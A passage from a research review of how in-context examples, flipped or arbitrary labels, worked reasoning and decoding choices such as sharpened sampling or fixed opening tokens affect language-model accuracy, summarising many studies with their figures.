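With flipped labels, the accuracy of the largest version of GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing, and that of the smaller versions hardly changed. Google's PaLM, a base model, fell as low as 31%. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a label's usual meaning as they get larger. This result was not certain in advance, since a larger model presumably also has a firmer grasp of what "positive" means. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*,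 repeated the test with 16 demonstrations on other families of models and again found that flipped labels swayed the larger ones more.

Training mattered as well as size. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below chance, even when every label was flipped. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, was also trained to follow instructions but did score below chance. A more likely explanation is the content of Flan-PaLM's training prompts. They used ordinary words as labels and often described the task, so the model could usually answer without using the demonstrations.

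In another experiment, the same researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones lost little. On a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the one with 540 billion did much better. Recognising the task can't explain the largest model's result, because only the demonstrations link "foo" to either answer.

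Demonstrations with meaningless labels also produce new behaviour in a modest sense, because without them a model would almost never respond to a film review with "foo". But as with the labels "teal" and "ochre", the model may have learned during training how to apply an arbitrary code.

### Recognising a task and learning one

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Min and colleagues mostly used smaller models. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured both effects in the same models. They used random labels to estimate *task recognition*, the model's ability to infer the task from the kind of inputs and labels. To estimate *task learning*, its ability to pick up a new mapping from inputs to labels, they used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. Because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative", they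 randomly reassigned these labels to the classes for every prompt.

Both tests covered 16 datasets and three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, performance stayed roughly flat as models grew and received more demonstrations. Even the smallest models did better than guessing. A GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat it by about 10 points with only eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, but large ones improved steadily as demonstrations were added. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with correct natural labels, but the largest LLaMA model did not. The improvement was weaker on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

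So an experiment with a small model and few demonstrations will mostly find recognition, while one with a large model and many demonstrations will find learning too. Pan and colleagues note, however, that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model handles the new labels by matching the pattern to concepts from its training. Their experiments measure whether a model can follow a mapping it has not seen, but don't establish how it does so.

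### Training a model to follow arbitrary labels

If Flan-PaLM ignored flipped labels because its training rarely required it to use the demonstrations, different training should change that. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Jerry Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets. They replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols and removed the instructions, so the model could infer the task only from the demonstrations. They called this *symbol tuning*.

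The new training data contained no flipped labels, yet after training the models' answers matched flipped labels more often, by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion. On average, the match rate rose from far below chance to close to it. On some datasets it was well above chance, which was not true of Flan-PaLM on any dataset.

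Symbol tuning changes the weights, so it is not evidence of what a prompt can do by itself. It does suggest that a model's response to a misleading prompt depends partly on a tendency that training can strengthen or weaken, so it is risky to generalise from one model to language models in general. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6% when the prompt included ordinary labels and instructions.

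### How many examples a reversal takes

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, doubted that more demonstrations would eventually make up for a model's low prior on swapped sentiment labels. They found that open models such as LLaMa-2-70B predicted flipped labels with accuracy well above guessing. But the models remained much less certain than with normal labels, and the gap stopped closing even when the demonstrations filled the whole context window. If swapped sentiment were simply an unlikely task, the models should have kept improving with more demonstrations, as an ordinary learning algorithm does when evidence against its starting assumption accumulates.

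The context windows in earlier tests may have been too short to hold enough demonstrations. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could read a million tokens. The model had to classify financial news as negative, neutral or positive, but with the labels rotated so that negative became neutral, neutral became positive and positive became negative. It did badly with few demonstrations, but as the number rose towards 2,000, its accuracy on the rotated labels approached its accuracy on the normal ones. Its confidence first dropped and then rose sharply, as one would expect if it initially gave weight to both the normal and rotated meanings and then settled on the rotated ones.

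Bigelow and colleagues used the same rotated labels to test their Bayesian formula. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.96. The model needed substantially more demonstrations to follow the rotated labels than to imitate a psychopath or a narcissist. This may be because training text contains many unpleasant characters but very few people who consistently call good financial news negative.

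Testing a model on a rule that no training text could contain is stricter than swapping familiar labels. Agarwal and colleagues generated random rules that sorted lists of 16, 32 or 64 numbers into two classes. With up to 2,048 demonstrations per class, Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better than guessing and nearly matched a standard algorithm that labels each new item according to the most similar known ones. The model must have learned the particular rule from the prompt, although it probably learned how to compare new cases with similar old ones during training.

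Prompts are still a limited way to teach a model. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. When the number of available examples rose from 30 to about 150, the accuracy of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model hardly changed with prompting alone (64.6% to 64.2%), but rose from 62.6% to 72.6% with fine-tuning.

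### A measure that is always zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) argues that small models cannot reverse the meaning of labels. Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using up to eight demonstrations per prompt. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

The rate had to be zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. If a review is positive, its flipped label is negative, and no answer can be both. A model would score zero whether it reversed every label or ignored the demonstrations.

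After eight demonstrations with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label for 47.4% of the film reviews in SST-2, a standard dataset, and the flipped label for 52.6%. That is about chance, so the model had not learned the reversed rule. The demonstrations still changed many of its answers. Without them, it was right on 90.4% of the reviews, so at least 43% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong.

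Other models in the study came closer to a reversal. The base version of the same Llama model scored 83.4% with two flipped demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. Its accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped at eight, where it agreed with the flipped labels 62.6% of the time. On hate speech, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.1% with correct demonstrations and 36.4% with flipped ones. By contrast, Gemma-3-4B still labelled 81.6% of the film reviews correctly.

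The prompts also made it unnecessarily hard for a model to reverse its labels. Each one began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted. A model that gave the true label may have been following the instruction rather than failing to learn the mapping. Jerry Wei and colleagues used prompts with only inputs and outputs, and four times as many demonstrations.

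Krishna Kumar's evidence is stronger for tasks with more than two labels. On news articles with four possible topics and rotated labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the rotated one 20.8% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The other 35% of its answers matched neither. The demonstrations partly disrupted the model's original way of answering but did not get it to adopt the rotated labels. Overall, the data support the modest conclusion that eight demonstrations rarely produce a full reversal in models of this size.

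Wang and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with even smaller models, but their measure can mislead in the opposite direction. They report that every model did better on flipped labels with demonstrations than without. A model that is 80% accurate without demonstrations matches flipped labels only 20% of the time, so it could gain 25 points and still follow the original meanings more often than not.

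### Correct examples can do harm too

Min and colleagues found that wrong labels could be nearly harmless, but Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that correct demonstrations could make a model worse. They changed openings like "I can say" in film reviews to "I can't say" and updated the labels, so that positive examples became correct negative ones. They then tested models on ordinary reviews, with 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis.

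Accuracy fell as the share of altered demonstrations rose, sometimes below what it was with no demonstrations. The models came from several families and generations, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Qiu and colleagues suggest that when many demonstrations contain a negation, a model may treat reversing an apparently positive sentence as part of the task and do so where it shouldn't.

Neither simple hypothesis predicts this result. The task was clear and every label was correct, yet the model picked up something from the demonstrations that made its answers worse. Checking that every example in a prompt is correct therefore does not guarantee that the examples will help.

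### Altering the reasoning in worked examples

Chain-of-thought demonstrations have more parts to alter than demonstrations that give only answers. In their 2023 study *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh divided chain-of-thought demonstrations into symbols, patterns and text. In the worked example about Roger's tennis balls, the symbols are the numbers, the pattern is the form of an equation such as 5 + 6 = 11, and the text is the wording around it. They altered one of these at a time and measured the effect on the answers of three large language models.

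Madaan and colleagues found that the particular symbols in a demonstration made little difference, so abstract placeholders could replace numbers. Consistent patterns and text in a style common on the web mattered much more. Inaccurate demonstrations hurt performance on some tasks and improved it on others. They concluded that worked steps may show a model what kind of answer a problem calls for more than how to solve it.

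This looks like task recognition again, but it concerns only the reasoning the user supplies. The reasoning the model writes has a different role, because the model's answer can build on it. A flawed demonstration can still prompt the model to write its own steps, and if those steps are correct, the model can reach the right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues went further, giving Gemini 1.5 Pro a long list of competition mathematics problems without solutions, followed by four worked examples to set the format. The model did at least as well as when all the listed problems came with solutions. They suggest that the solutions were redundant because the model had already seen so much mathematics in training.

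Solutions did help on eight other reasoning tasks, including sorting words and counting objects. A standard prompt with a list of problems gave an average success rate of 77.1%. Adding solutions that the model had written earlier and that reached the right answer raised the average to 83%. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more when a task has conventions that the model can't guess from the problems.

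Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the problems in the demonstrations but didn't change the worked steps or answers, which were still correct. One demonstration asks how many marbles there are after 7 join the first 4, and they added that the marbles weighed 50 kg at first and 100 kg in the end. Although the worked steps ignored the irrelevant numbers, adding them could substantially lower accuracy on new problems that had none, especially for smaller models and harder problems.

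### What is missing for frontier models

A search found no flipped-label tests on the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. In older results, larger models generally learn a mapping from fewer demonstrations. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments with personas, Llama-3.1-70B began to match the persona after only a few demonstrations, while smaller models often needed more. This suggests that a frontier model would pick up a flipped rule quickly. But frontier models are also trained extensively to follow instructions and give correct answers, and Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels suggests that such training can make a model less likely to follow a flipped rule.

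A reasoning model might write that the labels in the prompt appear to be swapped, then infer whether the user made a mistake or wants the swapped labels. Its accuracy would then depend on how it interprets the user's intentions as well as on its ability to learn the mapping, so the flipped-label test would no longer measure what it measured in 2023.

The nearest evidence comes from *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from new information in the prompt. *CL-bench* presents case studies of models including Gemini 3 Pro and some from OpenAI's GPT series, and concludes that frontier models still neglect or misapply such information. The cases mostly illustrate failures, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that even very capable models sometimes fall back on what they already know when a prompt gives them new information to use.

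## Accuracy trends that examples and reasoning reverse

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, but on some tasks they do worse, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. One cause is that a model can rely on what it learned in training instead of new information in the prompt, and larger models have learned more. Giving the model a single example or having it write out its reasoning can sometimes reverse the trend.

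*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for such tasks. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes after tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

### A new value for π

One winning task, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol a new meaning and then asks about it:

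> Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π?

The model has two options, 4 (the right answer) and 3, and its answer is whichever it gives the higher probability. In every family of models, the largest model did worse than the smallest, presumably because larger models associate π more strongly with 3.14.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the contest's tests on PaLM. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table shows its accuracy on Redefine with the question alone, with one solved example, and with the same example plus written reasoning.

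| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| One example | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| One example with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

The example raised the largest model's accuracy from 44.1% to 65.3%, so it corrected the model's answer on at least 21% of the questions. The model always answered with the more probable of the two options, so each correction reversed which option was more probable.

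Much of the upward trend in the last row comes from the smallest model getting worse with reasoning. The largest model gained only six points. The scoring also changed, because with reasoning the model had to write out its answer, and an answer in the wrong form counted as an error.

### Where examples helped and where they did harm

McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples per prompt with three families of models and found that accuracy trends improved on most tasks. On some tasks, examples raised accuracy at every model size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. This happened with DeepMind's Gopher models on Redefine and with Anthropic's models on Memo Trap, which asks for a famous quotation with a different ending.

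Examples lowered accuracy on two tasks. In the first, the model has to round a number to a given number of significant figures, and examples lowered accuracy for all the models tested. Rounding 93786.33378597 to two significant figures gives 94000, while the wrong option, 93786.33, has two decimal places. The second task inserts "not" into quiz questions, so the model has to say whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Examples made Anthropic's larger models worse at this.

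Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier *distractor task*, such as answering the quiz question as if "not" were missing. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and get the answer wrong, while the largest models can do the intended task. Accuracy therefore falls and then rises as models grow, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. The distractor task might also explain the harm from examples. An example that mainly teaches a model how to choose between options A and B may help it do the distractor task more reliably.

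In another task, Hindsight Neglect, the examples are correct but misleading, because they fit both the intended rule and a wrong one. Each describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. In all the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question describes someone who had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and who won. The bet was bad, with an expected loss of $46.70, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will call it good.

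With one extra example, PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.0% and its 62-billion-parameter model scored 61.3%. Adding reasoning to that example raised their scores to 56.5% and 90.8%, respectively.

### What one example did for PaLM

With the original prompts, four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling on PaLM. Adding one example to the prompt made the scaling curve roughly flat for Redefine and U-shaped for the other three. One of those three tests whether the model resists planted instructions, and another tests whether it can tell which new fact would help answer a question. In the third, Pattern Match Suppression, the model must end an alternating sequence unexpectedly, such as by continuing A, B, A, B, A with another A.

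Reasoning made accuracy rise steadily with model size on four tasks: Redefine, the negated questions, Hindsight Neglect and the test of useful facts. On the negated questions, the largest model scored 61.7% with one example and 89.0% with the same example plus reasoning.

The choice of example could greatly affect accuracy. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% when each question came with a different, randomly chosen example, but 0.2% when every question came with the same one. Adding reasoning to that fixed example raised the model's score to 52.2%. Wei, Kim and colleagues describe the resulting trend across model sizes as positive, which is inconsistent with their own figures, in which the 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% and the 62-billion one 42.0%.

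Reasoning could also lower accuracy, as on the significant figures task, where the largest model's score fell from 72.8% to 32.5%. Some of that drop may come from the change in scoring, but it should not have happened if reasoning reliably made correct answers more likely.

### A clearer task or a new ability

A reversed trend can mean that the examples clarified the task, or that the model gained a new ability. For Redefine, the first explanation is much more plausible. A model with 540 billion parameters can surely read the first digit of 462, and one example could hardly have taught it to. The gain on negated questions is harder to classify, because the written steps may have helped the model keep track of the "not".

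Several comparisons could separate the two explanations:

- **A fuller instruction.** If telling the model to ignore the usual value of π helps as much as an example does, the example probably worked by making the task clear.
- **An example that fits both tasks.** If the prompt redefines π as 35, its first digit is 3 under either meaning. Such an example shows the format without showing which meaning to use, so any improvement must come from something else.
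- **A harder problem with a clear instruction.** If reasoning still helps when the model already understands what to do, as with a long list of cup rearrangements, it is adding computation.

Sampling many answers would help only if the questions were open-ended instead of offering two options.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) applies a related control to much newer models. The models were given a random walk through a graph of fruit names and had to work out how the names were connected, without written reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. The models did clearly worse when the walk in the question was shuffled, so they must have been using its structure and not just eliminating unlikely names. But the system prompt only told them to "complete the pattern", so the examples may also have been needed to show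 which connection to report.

### Reasoning pulled towards likely words

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) separate what a model can do from what it answers by testing GPT-4 on shift ciphers. These ciphers move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "CAT" into "FDW".

Without reasoning, GPT-4 scored zero for most shift sizes. It averaged 32% when it decoded one letter at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could follow the procedure.

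Its accuracy with letters depended heavily on the answer. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of common words such as "mariner" but only 26% of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw", although the cipher and the number of letters were the same. The table shows how often its letter-by-letter steps and its final answer were right, out of 100 attempts at each kind of word.

| Answer | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
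|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense string | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

When GPT-4 gave the right answer for a common word, its steps usually contained a mistake. If the steps spell "STAZ", GPT-4 may write "STAY" because it is a real word. This corrects the answer if the message was "STAY" but makes it wrong if the message was "STAZ". GPT-4 decoded 16 nonsense strings correctly letter by letter, but its final answer was wrong for nine of them.

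When Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, accuracy fell to about what it was without reasoning, so the content of the steps still mattered. A nearly correct string of letters probably narrows the answer to a few words, from which the model picks a likely one. Reasoning therefore let GPT-4 give many answers it otherwise could not, but the model's habits from training still strongly influenced the result.

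Accuracy was also unusually high at a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide puzzle solutions. GPT-4 recovered from faulty steps on 55 of 100 common words at that shift, compared with 34 at a shift of four, which is easier but less common. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the 13-place cipher gave GPT-4 a second way to reach the answer, independent of the steps.

### Worked examples that distract

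Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) show in *Don't Take Things Out of Context* how a correct example can lead a model to a wrong answer. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how many pans of cupcakes Mary should bake if she has six jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates eight cupcakes and each pan holds 12. The correct answer is 6 × 8 / 12 = 4.

Whether the model answered the same question correctly depended on the example it was given. Without an example, it answered 5. With a worked example about buying parts for a bicycle, it answered 4. With a different example, about jars that each held 160 quarters, it took the 160 from the example and calculated 6 × 160 / 8 / 12 = 10.

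They then tested 45 different examples, one at a time, on 1,319 school mathematics questions. Accuracy averaged 67.7% and varied by only about four points between the best and worst examples. But the model was always right on only 146 questions and always wrong on 52. On the other 85%, it was right with some examples and wrong with others. These changes mostly cancelled out, so accuracy stayed nearly constant even though many answers changed.

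The share of errors that came from distraction is less clear. Yan and colleagues examined 180 errors on questions that the model usually got right, and found only 17 in which it had visibly copied information from the example. They estimated from the model's attention patterns that distraction caused about 60% of the errors. Blocking attention to the suspect tokens raised accuracy on the school mathematics questions only from 70.3% to 71.2%, but added nearly six points on another mathematics test.

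Qiu and colleagues' experiment with negated film reviews gives better evidence that the content of correct examples can reduce accuracy. When every example contained a negation, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing reviews with irrelevant facts reduced accuracy much less, so the drop was not simply a failure to recognize the task. The negations barely affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models.

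Even excellent examples can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models detailed solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. The solutions were written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, one example lowered accuracy by about 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy fell less on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

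The models sometimes treated similar problems as identical. In one case, the example and the question both involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied a step about making two groups add up to 18, though the question was about divisibility by 22. In another, the model had to avoid three occupied chairs in a row but also ruled out two in a row.

The examples did contain useful information. Wang, Liang and colleagues improved accuracy by having models first compare the two problems and extract a general strategy, then solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 34% with no example to 48% with this method. The harm therefore came at least partly from how the models used the examples.

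### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The original contest's tasks are less informative about newer models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on these tasks mostly stayed the same or improved as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers therefore looked for tasks on which more reasoning would lower accuracy.

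In one task, the model is given an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant mathematical statements, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but as its reasoning grew longer, it kept returning to the irrelevant statements and its accuracy fell to about 85–90%. The models also attempted complicated solutions to trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. Adding irrelevant material to these questions could improve o3's accuracy, apparently because it made the puzzle harder to recognise.

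In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours spent studying was the best predictor, but with longer reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. For every model except o3-mini, adding eight or 16 examples of students with their grades removed the decline in accuracy that longer reasoning had caused.

The measured effect of longer reasoning can depend on how researchers vary its length. Gema and colleagues sometimes told models how much to reason, and sometimes took five answers to the same question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. In the second test, an answer may be long because the model was already having trouble with the question. On logic puzzles, all nine models did worse in their longer answers, but when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, four models improved with more of it and the others showed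 no clear trend. Claude Opus 4's decline on the fruit question is better evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because it appeared in both tests.

The same difficulty affects *Know When to Stop* (2026), which found that a small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME problems fell sharply as its answers grew longer. Harder problems usually require longer answers, so this pattern could appear even if every extra step helped.

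Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of the reasoning directly by inserting the word "Wait" when a model would have stopped early and cutting it off when it reached a limit. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell slightly to 54.9% at 16,000. In one case, the model correctly answered 220, then changed its answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have overcounted.

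Zhou and colleagues also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Those counts do not fit their accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 61 changes to wrong answers and 43 to right ones, which should have lowered accuracy, but they report that it rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. The accuracy figures support the more modest conclusion that extra reasoning eventually stopped helping and then did slight harm.

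*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes this rise and fall as common. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step is 99% reliable and the model never corrects a mistake, all 100 steps in a chain are right only 37% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the failures to limits on how much earlier text a model can attend to. It also cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable.

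## Experiments that draw reasoning from base models without examples

Worked examples may improve a model's reasoning by teaching it something new, or only by bringing out reasoning it learned in training. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the examples and changing only how they generate text from the model. If the model still reasons well, the examples can't have taught it to. Such results are the strongest evidence that prompting mostly changes how likely a model is to answer correctly.

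### Reasoning behind an unlikely first word

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models questions in the form "Q: ... A:", with no examples and no instruction to reason. Under greedy decoding, the models usually gave a direct answer, which was often wrong. Wang and Zhou then started an answer with each of the ten most likely first tokens and let the model continue greedily.

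In one question, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. The total is 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64. PaLM 2 Large, a Google base model, answered $60 under greedy decoding, and responses that started with several other first tokens also gave $60. But the response that started with the tenth most likely first token began "We can calculate", and in it the model worked out the full price, subtracted the discount and reached $64.

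A majority vote over these paths would have chosen the wrong answer. Wang and Zhou instead measured the model's confidence in each final answer by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position of the answer. The gap averaged 0.994 on the path that ended in $64 and 0.029 on the greedy path. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 88% of the most confident paths contained written reasoning.

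Searching over first tokens and choosing the most confident path raised PaLM 2 Large's accuracy on the full GSM8K test from 34.8% to 63.2%, and that of Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, from 9.9% to 25.1%. Random sampling with a majority vote raised PaLM 2 Large's accuracy only to 40.6%, because the model nearly always started with a direct answer. When the prompt included an instruction to reason, the same model scored 75.1% with a single greedy response, so the search recovered about 70% of the gain from the instruction.

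The method helped much less on longer artificial problems. When the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after two possible flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%. With four possible flips it rose only from 48% to 55%, close to guessing, because the model wrote out the flips but lost track of the coin. Wang and Zhou found that correct reasoning was usually available for problems of one or two steps but scarce for those of three or more. They thought worked examples did play a "teaching" role on these longer problems, for instance by showing the model that it should record the current state after every step.

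### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) applied the same idea to whole responses. They raised the probability of every possible response to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to one, so a response that had been twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. The method needs no examples, further training or answer key.

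Sharpening the distribution over whole responses differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with "So" 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts with "The" and splits evenly between two continuations, so each of those responses has a probability of 30%. Raising each response's probability to the fourth power gives the "So" response a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and each of the others 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the probability of the "So" response rises to 61%. Lowering the temperature by the same factor applies that power to the first word's probabilities instead, giving 0.4⁴ for "So" and 0.6⁴ for "The", so the model starts with "So" only 16% of the time.

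In this example, sharpening can also change the most probable answer while the most probable response stays the same. If both of the "The" responses reach the same answer, sharpening lowers that answer's probability from 60% to 39%. This can happen because an answer's probability is the sum over all the reasoning that leads to it.

Nobody can do the rescaling exactly for a real model because there are too many possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling when only relative probabilities are known. Their program builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it picks a random point in the text and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or discards the new version based on how probable each version is under the base model, correcting for how likely each was to be proposed.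 It repeats this ten times per block, so a typical response uses about nine times as many tokens as usual.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened responses | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
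| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, sharpening came within four points of reinforcement learning. Sharpening did better on a programming test, though the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct provides weaker evidence because it is instruction-tuned and reinforcement learning hardly improved its mathematics.

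Most of the improvement came from the low temperature, an ordinary setting that requires no extra computation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points. Longer responses can't explain much of the rest, since the average length rose only from 600 to 679 tokens.

Sharpening did not help reliably on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. With sharpening, the model scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% with greedy decoding. After reinforcement learning, it scored about 23% in both years. Sharpening also raised the share of responses that got stuck in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because repetitive text is very probable. Sharpening can only favour text that is already likely under the model, and on these problems the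 likeliest text was often not good reasoning.

### Fixing the first two tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a much cheaper way to improve reasoning. They split a response into its opening c and its continuation y, so that for a prompt x

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

A model may continue very well from an opening that it rarely writes. To test this, the experimenters supplied the opening and let the model write the rest, with its weights unchanged. In the earlier sum over reasoning, this removes every path that begins differently but doesn't change how the model continues from the supplied opening.

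The idea came from the responses of Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI. Half of its correct responses on MATH-500 began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its wrong ones.

Their search for good openings uses no answer key. It first finds the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model is most likely to write, averaged over 100 training problems. With each opening, the model then answers 30 problems 16 times each. The search measures how much the 16 answers to a problem disagree by their entropy, which is zero if they are all the same and one bit if they split evenly between two answers. It selects the opening with the lowest average entropy.

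For Olmo, the selected opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay", which lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. A model can give consistent answers that are wrong, so Wang and colleagues scored 500 openings against the correct answers. The selected opening ranked eighth, with 77.3% on MATH-500 compared with 78.4% for the best.

They used the same opening for every problem in every test. The table shows how often a single response from Olmo was correct.

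| Test | No fixed opening | Fixed opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2023, harder competition problems | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024, harder still | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| HumanEval, programming | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

For Qwen3-14B, the search selected "Alright" followed by a comma, which raised the model's MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 86.6%, almost exactly its score after reinforcement learning. For Olmo, GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser that did have access to correct answers, produced the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully". This raised the MATH-500 score only to 67.0%, although it looks much more like an instruction to reason than "Okay" does.

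Every prompt in these tests told the model to work step by step, with or without the fixed opening. The experiment shows that Olmo could do far better than it did with that instruction alone, and that two tokens with no information about the problem were enough to produce the improvement. Unlike Wang and Zhou's experiment, it doesn't show that a model reasons well with no instruction at all.

Reinforcement learning seems to work partly by making the model more likely to produce such openings on its own. It raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65. When the original base model continued from openings the trained model had written, its accuracy on MATH-500 matched the trained model's.

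The opening words account for less of the trained model's advantage on the hardest problems. Olmo's score on AIME 2024 nearly doubled but stayed 12 points below the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin with "Alright" on 120 AIME problems and recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They recovered 90.5% by also using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, at about 4% of positions. Simple rules could not replace those later choices. Forcing "Wait" at set points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

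Wang and colleagues found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the opening that improved Qwen3-14B's mathematics lowered its programming score from 86.3% to 82.6%.

### Whether the opening only makes responses longer

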